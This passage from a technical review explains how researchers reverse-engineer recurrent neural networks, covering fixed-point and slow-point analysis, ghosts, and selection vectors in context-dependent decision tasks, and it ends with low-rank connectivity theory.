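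The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of three bits. Another 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and two had four unstable directions. Three separate copies of the one-unit memory would also store three bits, but they would have a different set of fixed points:

| Number of unstable directions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
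| Three separate one-unit memories | 8 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained network | 8 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Twelve pairs of memories differ in one bit, and the separate units would have one saddle for each pair. In the trained network, some pairs had more than one saddle between them, which the task apparently did not require. Sussillo and Barak also could not identify a use for the two points with four unstable directions, whose outgoing trajectories seemed to connect three memories.

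To test whether the saddles take part in switching, they chose the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) and increased the size of the input pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse grew, the trajectory passed closer and closer to a saddle, until the network switched to the new memory. The saddle therefore marks the threshold for switching. This test is stronger evidence than a plot of fixed points, although it covers only one of the 24 one-bit transitions.

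*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) repeated the task and found the same eight attractors. The saddles had one, two or three unstable directions, as in the three separate units. The study also started trajectories a small distance from each fixed point and recorded where they went. Trajectories from every unstable point reached at least two other fixed points, mostly nearby attractors.

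### An oscillation around a fixed point

Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to output a sine wave, so its activity never settled at a fixed point. The wave's frequency depended on a constant input, with 51 input values for frequencies from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit of time.

For each input value, the search found a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the hidden state traced. The four slowest oscillations each had a second fixed point outside the loop, and Sussillo and Barak left these second points out of the analysis. All 51 central points had exactly two unstable directions, with a pair of complex eigenvalues a ± bi. In the linear system, a displacement in these directions grows in proportion to e^(at) and rotates through b radians per unit of time.

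If this linear description is right, b should equal the frequency of the output. The two agreed closely for all 51 inputs, even though the trajectories ran far from the fixed points. Sussillo and Barak also checked the second inequality along each trajectory and found that the linear term was always at least twice the quadratic one.

Since a is positive, the linear system would spiral outwards forever, so it does not explain the size of the oscillation. The nonlinear terms must stop the growth and keep the network on its loop. The 2019 study again found a single fixed point in the middle of each oscillation.

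### Ghosts

Sussillo and Barak's second two-variable system shows how a network can slow down where it has no fixed point:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + 1/4 + a)

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

At a fixed point, x₁ = x₂ and (x₁ − 1/2)² = −a. For negative a there are two fixed points, a saddle and an attractor, which merge at a = 0 and disappear for positive a. The function q still has a local minimum at (1/2, 1/2 + a/2), where both velocities are −a/2 and q is a²/4.

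The Jacobian at this ghost has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and its eigenvalues are 0 and −2. Sussillo and Barak give the second as −√2, which must be a misprint, since the eigenvalues must add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, −2. Nearby trajectories converge along (1, −1), the eigenvector for −2. The state drifts slowly past the ghost along (1, 1), the eigenvector for 0, because its velocity there is not quite zero.

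The gradient JᵀF vanishes at the ghost because the velocity points along the direction that the Jacobian sends to zero. According to Sussillo and Barak, this is the most common kind of local minimum in RNNs. The gradient would also vanish if every entry of the Jacobian were zero, but that is a much stricter condition in a large network.

For small positive a, a trajectory takes about 2π/√a time units to pass the ghost, which is about 63 units when a = 0.01 and 628 when a = 0.0001. In a task that lasts ten units, either ghost can function as a fixed point.

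The one-unit memory also has a ghost. A constant input of −0.6 removes its upper attractor, but at h = 0.741 the update moves the state by only 0.034, so a positive bit lasts until the twelfth step.

### A plane of slow points

The third trained network had to store two graded numbers. One input delivered one-second pulses with values between −1 and 1, at intervals of 5 to 30 seconds, and a second input signalled when a pulse was present. After each pulse, the network had to output the average of the last two values. It had 100 units and a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁷ after training.

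Sussillo and Barak found a surface of slow points in the network. A designer might instead give such a network a plane attractor, a two-dimensional surface of fixed points with one dimension for each stored number. At each slow point, two eigenvalues were close to zero and the other 98 described rapid decay. The hidden state therefore returned quickly to the surface after a disturbance but hardly moved along it.

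The optimiser also found two points on the surface where q was about 10⁻²¹. Sussillo and Barak treat them as fixed points but acknowledge that they might be ghosts. One point attracted the state along both dimensions of the surface, while the second attracted it along one dimension and repelled it along the other. When Sussillo and Barak simulated the network for 1,000 seconds without input, these two points determined where the state drifted. A normal trial lasted about 30 seconds, too short for the drift to matter much.

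Whether a point is slow enough depends on how long the network has to remember. The speed at a given q is √(2q), so one can work out how far the state would travel if it kept that speed:

| q | Speed per second | Distance in 30 seconds | Distance in 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.014 | 0.42 | 14 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.00045 | 0.013 | 0.45 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000014 | 0.0004 | 0.014 |

Sussillo and Barak plotted the surface with points up to q = 10⁻⁴, started the long simulations from points up to 10⁻⁷, and linearised around points just below 10⁻¹⁰. The loosest cutoff shows the shape of the surface well, but some of its points may be too fast to hold a number accurately between pulses.

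### Replacing the network with linear pieces

If the slow points explain the moving-average network, the linear systems around them should be able to do its work. Sussillo and Barak tested this by collecting 2,000 slow points and computing the Jacobian at each. At every time step, their replacement system found the slow point xₛ nearest to the current state and advanced the displacement δ from it by the rule

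dδ/dt = J δ + F(xₛ)

The full network processed a one-second pulse, because the strong input pushed the state far from the surface. The network and the replacement then ran from the same state for 20 seconds. By the end, the new pulse value should have been stored as the last value, and the old last value as the second-to-last.

The mean squared difference between the two systems was 0.0067 for the new value and 0.074 for the old one, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27 for pulses that range from −1 to 1. The linear pieces reproduced the storage of the new value well but the shift of the old value only roughly. They did not reproduce the response during the pulse, which the full network computed.

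A stricter cutoff would have made the linear systems more accurate, but the points would have covered less of the surface.

Sussillo and Barak also tested whether the surface depended on finely tuned weights. They added random noise to the recurrent weights, with standard deviations from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1, and tried 50 noisy networks at each level. At a standard deviation of 0.006, the output drifted visibly, but the mean squared error stayed below 0.01 on average. In one network with this much noise, the surface was still in about the same place, although q had risen at all the slow points and one fixed point now lay away from the surface. An analysis of only the exact fixed points would have missed most of what this network had in common with the original.

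### Software and directional fibres

Golub and Sussillo made the search easier in 2018 with FixedPointFinder, a toolbox for the machine-learning library TensorFlow. It computes the gradients by automatic differentiation, so users do not have to derive them by hand for a GRU or LSTM.

For a discrete-time network with update f, the quantity to minimise is the squared length of one step, |f(h) − h|². Its values cannot be compared directly with values of q. If a simulation of the continuous network moves each unit by a fraction α = 0.1 of its velocity per step, the squared step is 50 times smaller than q at the same state.

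Researchers still use the method in this form. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) analyses a network that can produce two rhythms. For each rhythm, the search starts from only six points, all close together: the average activity and five slightly perturbed copies of it. Sussillo and Barak used 600 starting points for the flip-flop network. A point counts as fixed if the squared step is below 10⁻¹⁰.

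Another approach depends less on lucky starting points. In *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, Katz and Reggia (2016) choose a fixed vector c and consider all states whose velocity is parallel to it, meaning that F(x) = αc for some number α. These states form the directional fibre of c. There are N equations for N + 1 unknowns (the N activities and α), so the solutions normally form a curve. Every fixed point lies on the fibre, at a point where α = 0.

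In the saddle example, if c = (1, 0), the second component of the velocity must be zero, so the fibre is the line x₂ = x₁/2. Along this line, α equals x₁(1 − x₁²)/2, which changes sign at x₁ = −1, 0 and 1, so the line passes through both attractors and the saddle.

In a larger network the fibre bends, so a program has to trace it in small steps. At each step, the program moves a short distance along the tangent, then uses Newton's method to return to the fibre. Katz and Reggia derive a step length that guarantees the program reaches the same state as continuous movement along the fibre would.

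This guarantee does not mean the program finds every fixed point, because a fibre can consist of separate pieces and the program stays on the piece where it starts. In one 64-unit network, Katz and Reggia found 694 fixed points only by following a fibre and another 476 only with a baseline solver. That solver, like the minimisation of q, can also stop at slow points.

### Learning the linear pieces with the network

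Even with a complete list of fixed points, a researcher must still choose which one to linearise around at a given moment. The nearest may not be the best, though it is a natural choice. Errors also accumulate when a linear approximation runs for many steps. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo address both problems in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) by training the linear approximation together with the RNN.

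Their approximation has its own state, a. At each step, a small additional network E takes the previous state and chooses an expansion point e = E(a(t−1)). The state then follows the RNN's linearisation around e:

a(t) − e = J(e) (a(t−1) − e) + K(e) (u(t) − u*)

J(e) contains the derivatives of the RNN's update with respect to its hidden state, and K(e) contains the derivatives with respect to its input. Both matrices come from the RNN's own weights, so only E needs extra parameters. u* is a reference input, usually zero.

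Training minimises a weighted sum of four quantities: the task error of the RNN, the task error of the linear approximation, the squared step of the RNN at each expansion point, and the squared distance between the states of the two systems. The third quantity pushes the expansion points towards fixed points. In a three-bit memory task, Smith and colleagues weighted the four quantities 3, 1, 100 and 10, respectively.

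They compared the jointly trained approximation with ordinary linearisation around the fixed points of a separately trained GRU network. The ordinary method received the network's true state before every step because it drifted too far when it ran freely. The jointly trained approximation ran freely for whole trials and still had a much smaller error.

However, joint training changed the mechanism. An ordinary GRU network solved the memory task with attractors at the eight memories and saddles between them, as in Sussillo and Barak's network. In the jointly trained network, the eight memories were marginally stable, with two or three eigenvalues of the discrete update within 0.025 of 1, the value that separates decay from growth. The approximation used no saddles. At each memory, the linearised network responded only to the three pulses that would flip a bit. In the state (−1, 1, −1), for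 example, these were +1 on the first input, −1 on the second and +1 on the third.

The mechanism also changed when Smith and colleagues began joint training from the weights of an ordinary trained GRU. The method is therefore good for building a network that linear pieces can explain, but the explanation may not apply to the network the researcher started with. The change was small in two other applications. One was a model of 202 neurons recorded while a monkey made reaching movements under 108 conditions. In that model, the approximation learned a single linear system and used it at every time step of every trial.

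### Where the method falls short

A search that starts from task trajectories can miss fixed points, and the analyst has no general way to tell whether it has. The problem is easier for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged. Each combination of active and inactive units defines a region where the network is exactly linear, so the analyst can solve for a fixed point in every region and check that the solution lies inside it. But a standard ReLU network with 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ regions, too many to check one by one.

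*Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) gives an exact method for finding all the fixed points of networks in which the hidden state can reach only some of the regions. In a test on a network with 17 fixed points, an approximate search using the same amount of computation generally failed to find them all. The exact method can still require too much computation for networks with more complex connectivity.

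A saddle's position and eigenvalues also describe the border between two basins only near the saddle. Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, trace the border outwards from the saddle, one linear region at a time. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, train a neural network to compute a function that is zero exactly on the border. They use this function to design the best input for pushing a system from one basin to another, which gives experimenters a prediction to test.

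The mathematical support for linearisation is weakest for graded memories. The Hartman–Grobman theorem states that a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linearisation near a fixed point, but only if no eigenvalue lies on the boundary between growth and decay. On a line or plane attractor, at least one eigenvalue does, so the theorem does not apply. The evidence for linearising such networks therefore comes from tests like the one with the 2,000 slow points. Smith and colleagues report that the theorem's limitation has not caused major problems in practice.

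Each set of fixed points is also computed for one constant input. For the flip-flop network, the fixed points at zero input show where the state goes after a pulse but not how the pulse moves it. If the input changes continuously, the fixed points can move before the state gets near them. Sussillo and Barak left time-varying inputs to future work. A search for fixed points also doesn't find limit cycles, and some flip-flop networks store their bits without any fixed points.

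Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether the method would help with higher-dimensional ones. Their networks had to store at most three bits or two numbers, so a few points or a single surface was enough to describe them. A ten-bit flip-flop network would need 1,024 memories, with 5,120 pairs differing in only one bit. Even a correct and complete list of its attractors and saddles could be too long for anyone to understand.

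## How networks select the relevant input and accumulate it (2013 to 2025)

Sussillo and Barak's memory networks had to respond to every pulse they received. Accumulating one stream of evidence while ignoring a simultaneous one is harder. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues used fixed-point analysis to explain how a trained network does this, and proposed that monkeys' brains do it the same way. Later studies have largely confirmed their account of the network but found other mechanisms that fit the brain recordings equally well.

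### The irrelevant input gets through

Two macaques watched a display of moving red and green dots for 750 milliseconds. The main direction of motion and the main colour each corresponded to one of two targets, and the strength of both varied from trial to trial. A mark on the screen indicated whether to judge motion or colour, and the monkey answered by looking at a target. The same dots could therefore require opposite answers depending on the mark. Both monkeys learned to base their choices mainly on the relevant feature.

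Mante and colleagues tested whether the brain filters out the irrelevant feature before it reaches the region that makes the decision. They recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals, which combine several neurons, in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps to control eye movements. Most neurons responded to a mixture of choice, motion, colour and context. The researchers therefore treated all the recordings from a monkey as one population state, although most came from separate sessions. They reduced this state to 12 principal components and used regression to find four perpendicular axes that tracked choice, motion, colour and context.

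As evidence accumulated, the state moved gradually along the choice axis. The dots also pushed it sideways, along the motion and colour axes, whether or not the feature was relevant. Strong irrelevant motion pushed the state further along the motion axis than relevant motion of medium strength, yet it had almost no effect on the choice. The size of the signal therefore could not explain whether it influenced the choice. Neither the choice axis nor the motion axis rotated between contexts to align the two only when motion was relevant.

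The colour signal in one of the two monkeys was ambiguous, which early filtering might explain. *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) used a different statistical method and also found both relevant and irrelevant sensory information in the prefrontal cortex.

### The selection vector

Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on a similar task. At each time step it received one noisy number for motion and one for colour, and two other inputs indicated the context. Training specified only the final output, +1 or −1. Both sensory inputs arrived at full strength in both contexts, so any selection had to happen inside the network.

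The search for fixed points, run with the sensory inputs off, found an approximate line attractor in each context, with a stable attractor at each end for the two choices. The state's position along the line stored the evidence so far. A brief motion pulse initially pushed the state about equally far along the line in both contexts. As the state then relaxed back to the line, it moved further along it in the motion context, but in the colour context the relaxation undid the push.

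 Linearisation around a point on the line, dδ/dt = Mδ, explains why. One eigenvalue of the Jacobian M is so close to zero that the derivation can treat it as exactly zero. Its ordinary (right) eigenvector ρ points along the line, so Mρ = 0. The matrix also has a left eigenvector s for the same eigenvalue, which satisfies sᵀM = 0. With s scaled so that s·ρ = 1,

d(s·δ)/dt = sᵀMδ = 0

The quantity s·δ therefore stays constant while the state relaxes. Immediately after a pulse i, it equals s·i. Once all other directions have decayed, only a displacement cρ along the line remains, and s·(cρ) = c. The pulse has thus moved the state along the line by

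c = s·i

Mante and colleagues call s the selection vector. If M were symmetric, s would point along the line and the network would integrate each input in proportion to its projection onto the line. In their network, s did not point along the line, and its direction changed with the context.

### The same pulse in two contexts

Two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Let x be the position along the line and y the distance from it:

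Motion context: dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −y

Colour context: dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = −y

In both contexts, every point on the line y = 0 is a fixed point. In the motion context, x + y stays constant, so the selection vector is (1, 1). In the colour context, x − y stays constant, so the selection vector is (1, −1).

Suppose that a motion pulse moves the state from (0, 0) to (1, 1):

| Time after the pulse | x in motion context | x in colour context | y in both |
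|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.86 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The pulse ends up moving the state by 2 in the motion context and by 0 in the colour context, as s·i predicts. A colour pulse of (1, −1) moves it by 0 in the motion context and by 2 in the colour context. If three motion pulses favour choice 1 and five colour pulses favour choice 2, the state ends at +6 in the motion context and at −10 in the colour context.

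A trained network has the same weights in both contexts, but the context input changes the units' activity and therefore their gains. These gains form the diagonal matrix D in the Jacobian −I + WD, so the same weights can produce a different selection vector in each context.

Mante and colleagues tested the explanation by applying one-millisecond pulses to the network at its fixed points. The linear systems' responses closely matched the full network's. Everywhere along each line, the selection vector was parallel to the relevant input and perpendicular to the irrelevant one.

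Input selection through a selection vector doesn't require a good line attractor. A network trained only on strong, noise-free evidence developed a saddle between two attractors, since the task didn't require prolonged accumulation, but it still selected its inputs through a selection vector.

The network's trajectories resembled the monkeys', except that the monkeys' sideways signals faded before the dots disappeared, while the network's lasted as long as the input. Mante and colleagues suggest that the brain weakens its sensory inputs once it has reached a decision.

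### Three ways to change the product

The effect of a pulse depends on both s and i, so a network could also solve the task by changing i. Marino Pagan and colleagues, including Mante and Sussillo, worked out the possibilities in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, which *Nature* published in November 2024. They write the difference between a pulse's effects when it is relevant and when it is irrelevant as

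Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi∥ + s̄·Δi⊥ + Δs·ī

Δ is the relevant value minus the irrelevant one, and a bar marks the average of the two. Δi∥ and Δi⊥ are the parts of the input change parallel and perpendicular to the line. The three terms are direct input modulation, indirect input modulation and selection-vector modulation. The formula assumes that the line has the same direction in both contexts, and a fourth term appears if it does not.

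The two-dimensional example can show each solution for a motion pulse:

| Solution | Pulse if relevant | Pulse if irrelevant | s if relevant | s if irrelevant | Difference in x at once | Final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-vector modulation | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Indirect input modulation | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Direct input modulation | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
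| Input switched off | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |

Switching off the input lowers its gain to zero. In this example, the change is half direct and half indirect modulation, because the removed input has equal components along the line and perpendicular to it.

Pagan and colleagues built networks with many mixtures of the three terms, and all of them produced average trajectories qualitatively similar to the monkeys', including a visible response to the irrelevant input. An input can remain strong in directions perpendicular to the selection vector, where it has no lasting effect on the choice. Zhang, Feng and Min found the same thing in networks with rank-one connectivity, which can use only input modulation (*Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, 2025). The resemblance between network and monkey trajectories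 was therefore weaker evidence for a turning selection vector than it had seemed.

The linearisation used in 2013 also could not have detected input modulation in that network. In the equation dx/dt = −x + Wφ(x) + Bu, the input term Bu is the same in both contexts, so any change in s·i, the product of the selection vector s and the input i, must come from s. If the state variable is the firing rate φ(x) instead, the input term becomes DBu, and D depends on the context. Changing the state variable leaves s·i the same but changes how much of its difference between contexts is attributed to s and how much to i.

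Pagan and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,000 trained networks using firing rates. Most still relied mainly on selection-vector modulation, so the 2013 conclusion held for trained networks. But their hand-built networks performed the task with other mixtures of mechanisms, so training had found only some of the possible solutions, and a brain may use one that training doesn't favour.

### Individual rats

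To find out which solutions animals use, Pagan and colleagues trained rats on an auditory version of the task. A rat heard 1.3 seconds of brief pulses, about 40 per second, each from the left or right and either high or low in pitch. In one context, it had to turn towards the side with more pulses. In the other, it had to turn right if more pulses were high and left if more were low. Because the timing of the pulses was random but known, the researchers could estimate the effect of a single pulse.

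The researchers recorded 3,495 putative single neurons in frontal areas of seven rats. For each rat and each feature, they estimated how far a pulse moved the population state along the choice axis in each context, then tracked the difference between contexts over time. Direct input modulation produces a difference immediately. With the other two mechanisms, the difference starts at zero and grows as the state relaxes.

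The results varied widely between rats, even though all of them performed well. They also varied within each rat, since how quickly the difference appeared for location did not predict how quickly it appeared for pitch.

These differences should also affect behaviour. In the example with selection-vector modulation, a motion pulse just before the choice moves the state by 1 in both contexts, so it should influence the choice equally whether or not motion is relevant. If the pulse comes earlier, its effects in the two contexts have time to diverge. Under direct input modulation, the difference between contexts should be the same for early and late pulses.

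Pagan and colleagues tested this link using pulses from the first half of the sound for the neural measure and from the second half for the behavioural one. Across the 14 combinations of rat and feature, the two measures had a strong negative correlation (r = −0.73), as the theory predicts. The correlation was about as strong for each feature alone, but less statistically certain because there were only seven rats. The result supports the idea that rats accumulate evidence along a line in state space, and shows that averaging over animals could hide differences in mechanism between them.

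### Fitting a small circuit inside a large network

A selection vector describes what the dynamics do to an input but doesn't identify the connections responsible. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, look for a small circuit whose activity accounts for that of the large network. Their model is

y = Qx

dx/dt = −x + f(w x + v u)

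z = c x

where y is the activity of the large network, x the activity of a few circuit nodes, u the task input and z the output. The function f is a ReLU. The columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and each gives the pattern of activity in the large network that corresponds to one node. An optimiser fits Q and the circuit's connections w, v and c to the network's activity and output together.

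Langdon and Engel first applied the method to a trained network of 50 units. They fitted a circuit of eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. The circuit explained 96% of the variance in the network's activity on test data. Each sensory node excited the matching choice node. The motion-context node inhibited the colour nodes, and the colour-context node inhibited the motion nodes.

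A good fit alone would not show that the large network works this way. If the fit were exact, the large network's recurrent matrix W should satisfy approximately

QᵀWQ = w

The fitting procedure never used W, so this is a genuine test. The entries of the two matrices had a correlation of 0.89.

The relation also shows how to test a single circuit connection. Adding a multiple of qᵢqⱼᵀ to W, where qᵢ and qⱼ are columns of Q, changes the connection from node j to node i. This changes many weights in the large network but no other connection in QᵀWQ. Langdon and Engel tested two connections this way, and both changes had the effects predicted from the circuit. When they weakened the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes, colour began to influence the network's choices on motion trials. When they weakened the connection from the red node to the right-choice node, the network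 chose right less often on colour trials.

They then trained 200 networks from different random weights. The fitted circuits differed in how evenly they treated the two sides, but all of them inhibited the irrelevant input. The same inhibition appeared in networks with a smoother activation function.

### Suppressed or still present?

This seems to contradict the 2013 finding that the irrelevant input remains strong. To investigate, Langdon and Engel trained a linear decoder (a kind of probe) to read the strength of motion from their network's activity. The motion signal was equally strong in both contexts along the decoder's axis, but it was much weaker along the fitted circuit's motion axis when motion was irrelevant.

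They then pushed the network's activity along each axis by the same amount. Pushing along the circuit's axis shifted the network's choices on motion trials, while pushing along the decoder's axis had little effect. The network contained a strong irrelevant signal, but mainly in a direction that did not drive its choices.

Langdon and Engel also found the 2013 selection vector in their networks and regard it as a local linear description of the inhibitory circuit. Pagan and colleagues instead classify an idealised version of this circuit as pure indirect input modulation. Inhibition can push a ReLU node below its threshold, where its gain is zero and its input has no effect. The two descriptions need not conflict, because the division between input and selection vector depends on the variable used to describe the state.

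When Langdon and Engel fitted their model to the 2013 monkey recordings, they again found that the irrelevant input was suppressed in both monkeys. The suppression was weaker when they removed the recurrent connections from the model. It was also weaker on error trials where the two features favoured opposite choices, as expected if a failure of suppression caused some of the errors.

The evidence for this mechanism is still much stronger in the trained networks than in the monkeys. The fitted axes captured only 11% and 7% of the variance in the two monkeys' recordings. The error trials show only a correlation, and nobody has tested whether stimulating the brain along these axes changes behaviour.

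### Data that can separate the accounts

Fitting more models to averaged recordings may not settle whether context changes the recurrent dynamics or the inputs. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models to prefrontal recordings from monkeys performing the task. A model whose recurrent dynamics changed with context fitted the recordings as well as one whose inputs changed subtly.

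Pulses provide more information, but they can identify only direct input modulation. In the two-dimensional example, selection-vector modulation and indirect input modulation both produce a difference of 2 − 2e⁻ᵗ along the line at every time t. Measuring the input's direction does not distinguish these two either, because a change in that direction matters only if it has a component along the average selection vector. Very fast recurrent dynamics could also look like direct input modulation if the recordings are too coarse in time.

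An experimenter would therefore have to estimate the selection vector s itself in each context. Pagan and colleagues suggest recording many neurons at once and inferring the dynamics from single trials. The experimenter could also displace the population's activity with a fixed pattern of stimulation, so that i is the same in both contexts. If the final movement along the choice axis differed between contexts, s must have changed.

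## Deriving the dynamics from the connection weights (2018 to 2026)

Fixed-point analysis describes how the hidden state moves but does not identify the weights that move it. Langdon and Engel inferred some connections from a trained network's activity. Low-rank theory instead starts from a weight matrix with a simple structure and derives the dynamics from it. The review *The geometry of cognition* (2026) likewise contrasts finding low-dimensional activity in recordings with specifying how connectivity produces it.

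### From N units to one variable

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, which *Neuron* published in 2018, split the weight matrix into a random part and a structured part:

W(i,j) = g χ(i,j) + m(i) n(j)/N

The entries of χ are random, with mean 0 and variance 1/N, and g scales them. The vectors m and n have one entry per unit. Their product has rank one, so every column is a multiple of m and every row is a multiple of n. Adding more such products raises the rank.

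Several older designs have this form. Hopfield's formula adds one product for each stored pattern. Each feedback loop from an output into the network also adds one product, so Sussillo and Barak's three-bit network, which had three outputs, was a random matrix plus three products.

The simplest case has one product, no random part and no input:

dx/dt = −x + m · (1/N) Σ n(j) tanh(x(j))

The sum is a single number, so the recurrent input always points along m. Any part of the state in another direction receives no input and decays. After a few time units the state is x = κm, and one variable describes the whole network:

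dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σ n(i) tanh(κ m(i))

If every m(i) is 1 and every n(i) is 2, this becomes dκ/dt = −κ + 2 tanh(κ), the continuous version of the one-unit memory.

A network of four units with unequal weights behaves in much the same way. Let m = (1, −1, 2, −2) and n = (2, −2, 1, −1). The 16 weights range from −1 to 1, and none of them looks like a memory. The equation for κ is

dκ/dt = −κ + tanh(κ) + ½ tanh(2κ)

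Its fixed points are 0 and about ±1.376. Near zero, tanh(κm) is approximately κm, so the equation becomes dκ/dt ≈ (σ − 1)κ, where

σ = (1/N) Σ m(i) n(i)

is the overlap of the two vectors. Here σ is 2, so the state moves away from zero and settles at one of the two outer points. The network stores one bit, and the overlap predicts this without a simulation.

### The overlap sets the gain

In a large network, one can describe the entries of m and n by their statistics. Suppose that they are Gaussian with mean zero and that the entries of m have variance 1. A standard result, Stein's lemma, then turns the sum into a product:

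dκ/dt = −κ + σ G κ

G is the gain averaged over all units. It is 1 at κ = 0 and falls as |κ| grows. If σ is below 1, κ decays to zero. If σ is above 1, |κ| grows until G falls to 1/σ, which happens at one positive and one negative value of κ.

For tanh, G requires numerical integration. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, use the similar function erf(½√π x), for which G = 1/√(1 + πκ²/2). The stable values are then κ = ±√(2(σ² − 1)/π):

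| Overlap σ | Stable values of κ | Time constant of return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 1.1 | ±0.37 | 5.8 |
| 2 | ±1.38 | 1.3 |
| 3 | ±2.26 | 1.1 |

When σ is close to 1, the network returns to its stable state very slowly, so it can average a noisy input over a long time.

Random weights make each unit's input more variable, which lowers the average gain and so reduces κ. Without structure, the activity decays to zero if g is below 1 and becomes chaotic if g is above 1. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic found an intermediate regime when structure and randomness have comparable strengths, in which individual units fluctuate chaotically but their average activity still lies along m, with a positive or negative κ.

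### Turning overlaps into a task

An input enters the network through another vector, I. Once the decaying parts have gone, the state is x = κm + vI, where v is a smoothed copy of the input signal. For Gaussian vectors, the equation becomes

dκ/dt = −κ + G(σκ + ρv)

where ρ is the overlap of n and I. The two connectivity vectors therefore have different roles: n determines which inputs affect κ, and m determines the pattern of activity that κ produces. A readout with weights w detects this pattern only if w overlaps with m.

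This is enough to design a network for a Go–Nogo task, in which the output must respond to stimulus A and ignore stimulus B. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic drew the input vectors I_A and I_B and the readout vector w at random, then set m = w and n = I_A. In a large network, random vectors are almost perpendicular, so σ is close to 0. When the variances and stimulus strength are 1 and the network uses the erf function, stimulus A drives κ to 0.57 and the output to 0.32, while stimulus B leaves both at zero.

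Recordings from single units would not reveal this simple structure, because both stimuli produce strong and varied responses across the network. The theory predicts that the response to A occupies two dimensions, I_A and m, while the response to B occupies only one. Random weights add errors to the readout that shrink in proportion to 1/√N.

A harder version of the task requires a response only when a fluctuating stimulus is strong enough on average. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic gave m and n another shared component, which created two stable states. A strong stimulus removes the lower state, and the network jumps to the upper one, much as a sustained input flips the one-unit memory. For a task in which a cue reverses the meaning of A and B, they combined two products and used the cue to raise the threshold for the wrong response.

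In the detection task, the theory also predicts that neurons with strong choice signals have stronger mutual connections than average. An experiment could test this by measuring activity and connections in the same animal, although random connectivity could hide the effect.

### What several populations add

Increasing the rank adds variables but does not by itself produce every kind of dynamics. In *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020) divided the units into populations, which are groups whose connectivity entries have the same Gaussian statistics. They proved that a network with only one population has at most two stable fixed points, whatever its rank.

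The reason is easiest to see when all the means are zero. In a rank-R network, an R-by-R matrix of overlaps couples the variables κ₁ to κ_R. With one population, the same gain G multiplies every entry of this matrix. At a nonzero fixed point, the matrix must scale the vector of κ values by 1/G, so the vector is an eigenvector. Only the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives stable states, one on each side of zero, so a single Gaussian population could not store the eight memories of the three-bit task.

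With several populations, each has its own gain, and the coupling between two variables is an average over populations:

coupling(r,s) = Σ α(p) σ(r,s,p) G(p)

Here α(p) is the fraction of units in population p, and σ(r,s,p) is the overlap within it. As the state moves, the gains change by different amounts, and so do the couplings. Beiran and colleagues proved that a rank-R network with enough populations can approximate any R-dimensional dynamical system over a bounded region. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them or that a person could interpret them.

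In *The role of population structure in computations through neural dynamics*, Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues (2021) studied which trained networks need distinct populations. In a summary for the seminar site World Wide, they report that networks could perform many tasks with a fully random population structure but needed a non-random one for flexible mappings from input to output. For the context-dependent task, trained low-rank networks used two populations, and the context cue changed the populations' gains.

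A rank-one example shows how this works. Half the units belong to population 1, where n overlaps with the motion input, and half belong to population 2, where n overlaps with the colour input. The weights are such that feedback cancels the leak, so κ stores the evidence, and for weak signals

dκ/dt = G₁ v_motion + G₂ v_colour

Each context cue drives one population so strongly that most of its units saturate and the population's gain falls from 1 to 0.1. Suppose three unit pulses of motion favour choice 1 and five of colour favour choice 2. In the motion context, κ ends at 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. In the colour context, it ends at 0.3 − 5 = −4.7. The network therefore makes opposite choices in the two contexts with the same weights.

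The theory also gives the selection vector s in terms of the weights. In a rank-one network that accumulates evidence, entry i of s is proportional to n(i) times the gain of unit i. If firing rates are the state variable, s is proportional to n alone, so its direction is fixed, which explains why Zhang, Feng and Min found only input modulation in such networks.

### Fitting a low-rank network to an ordinary one

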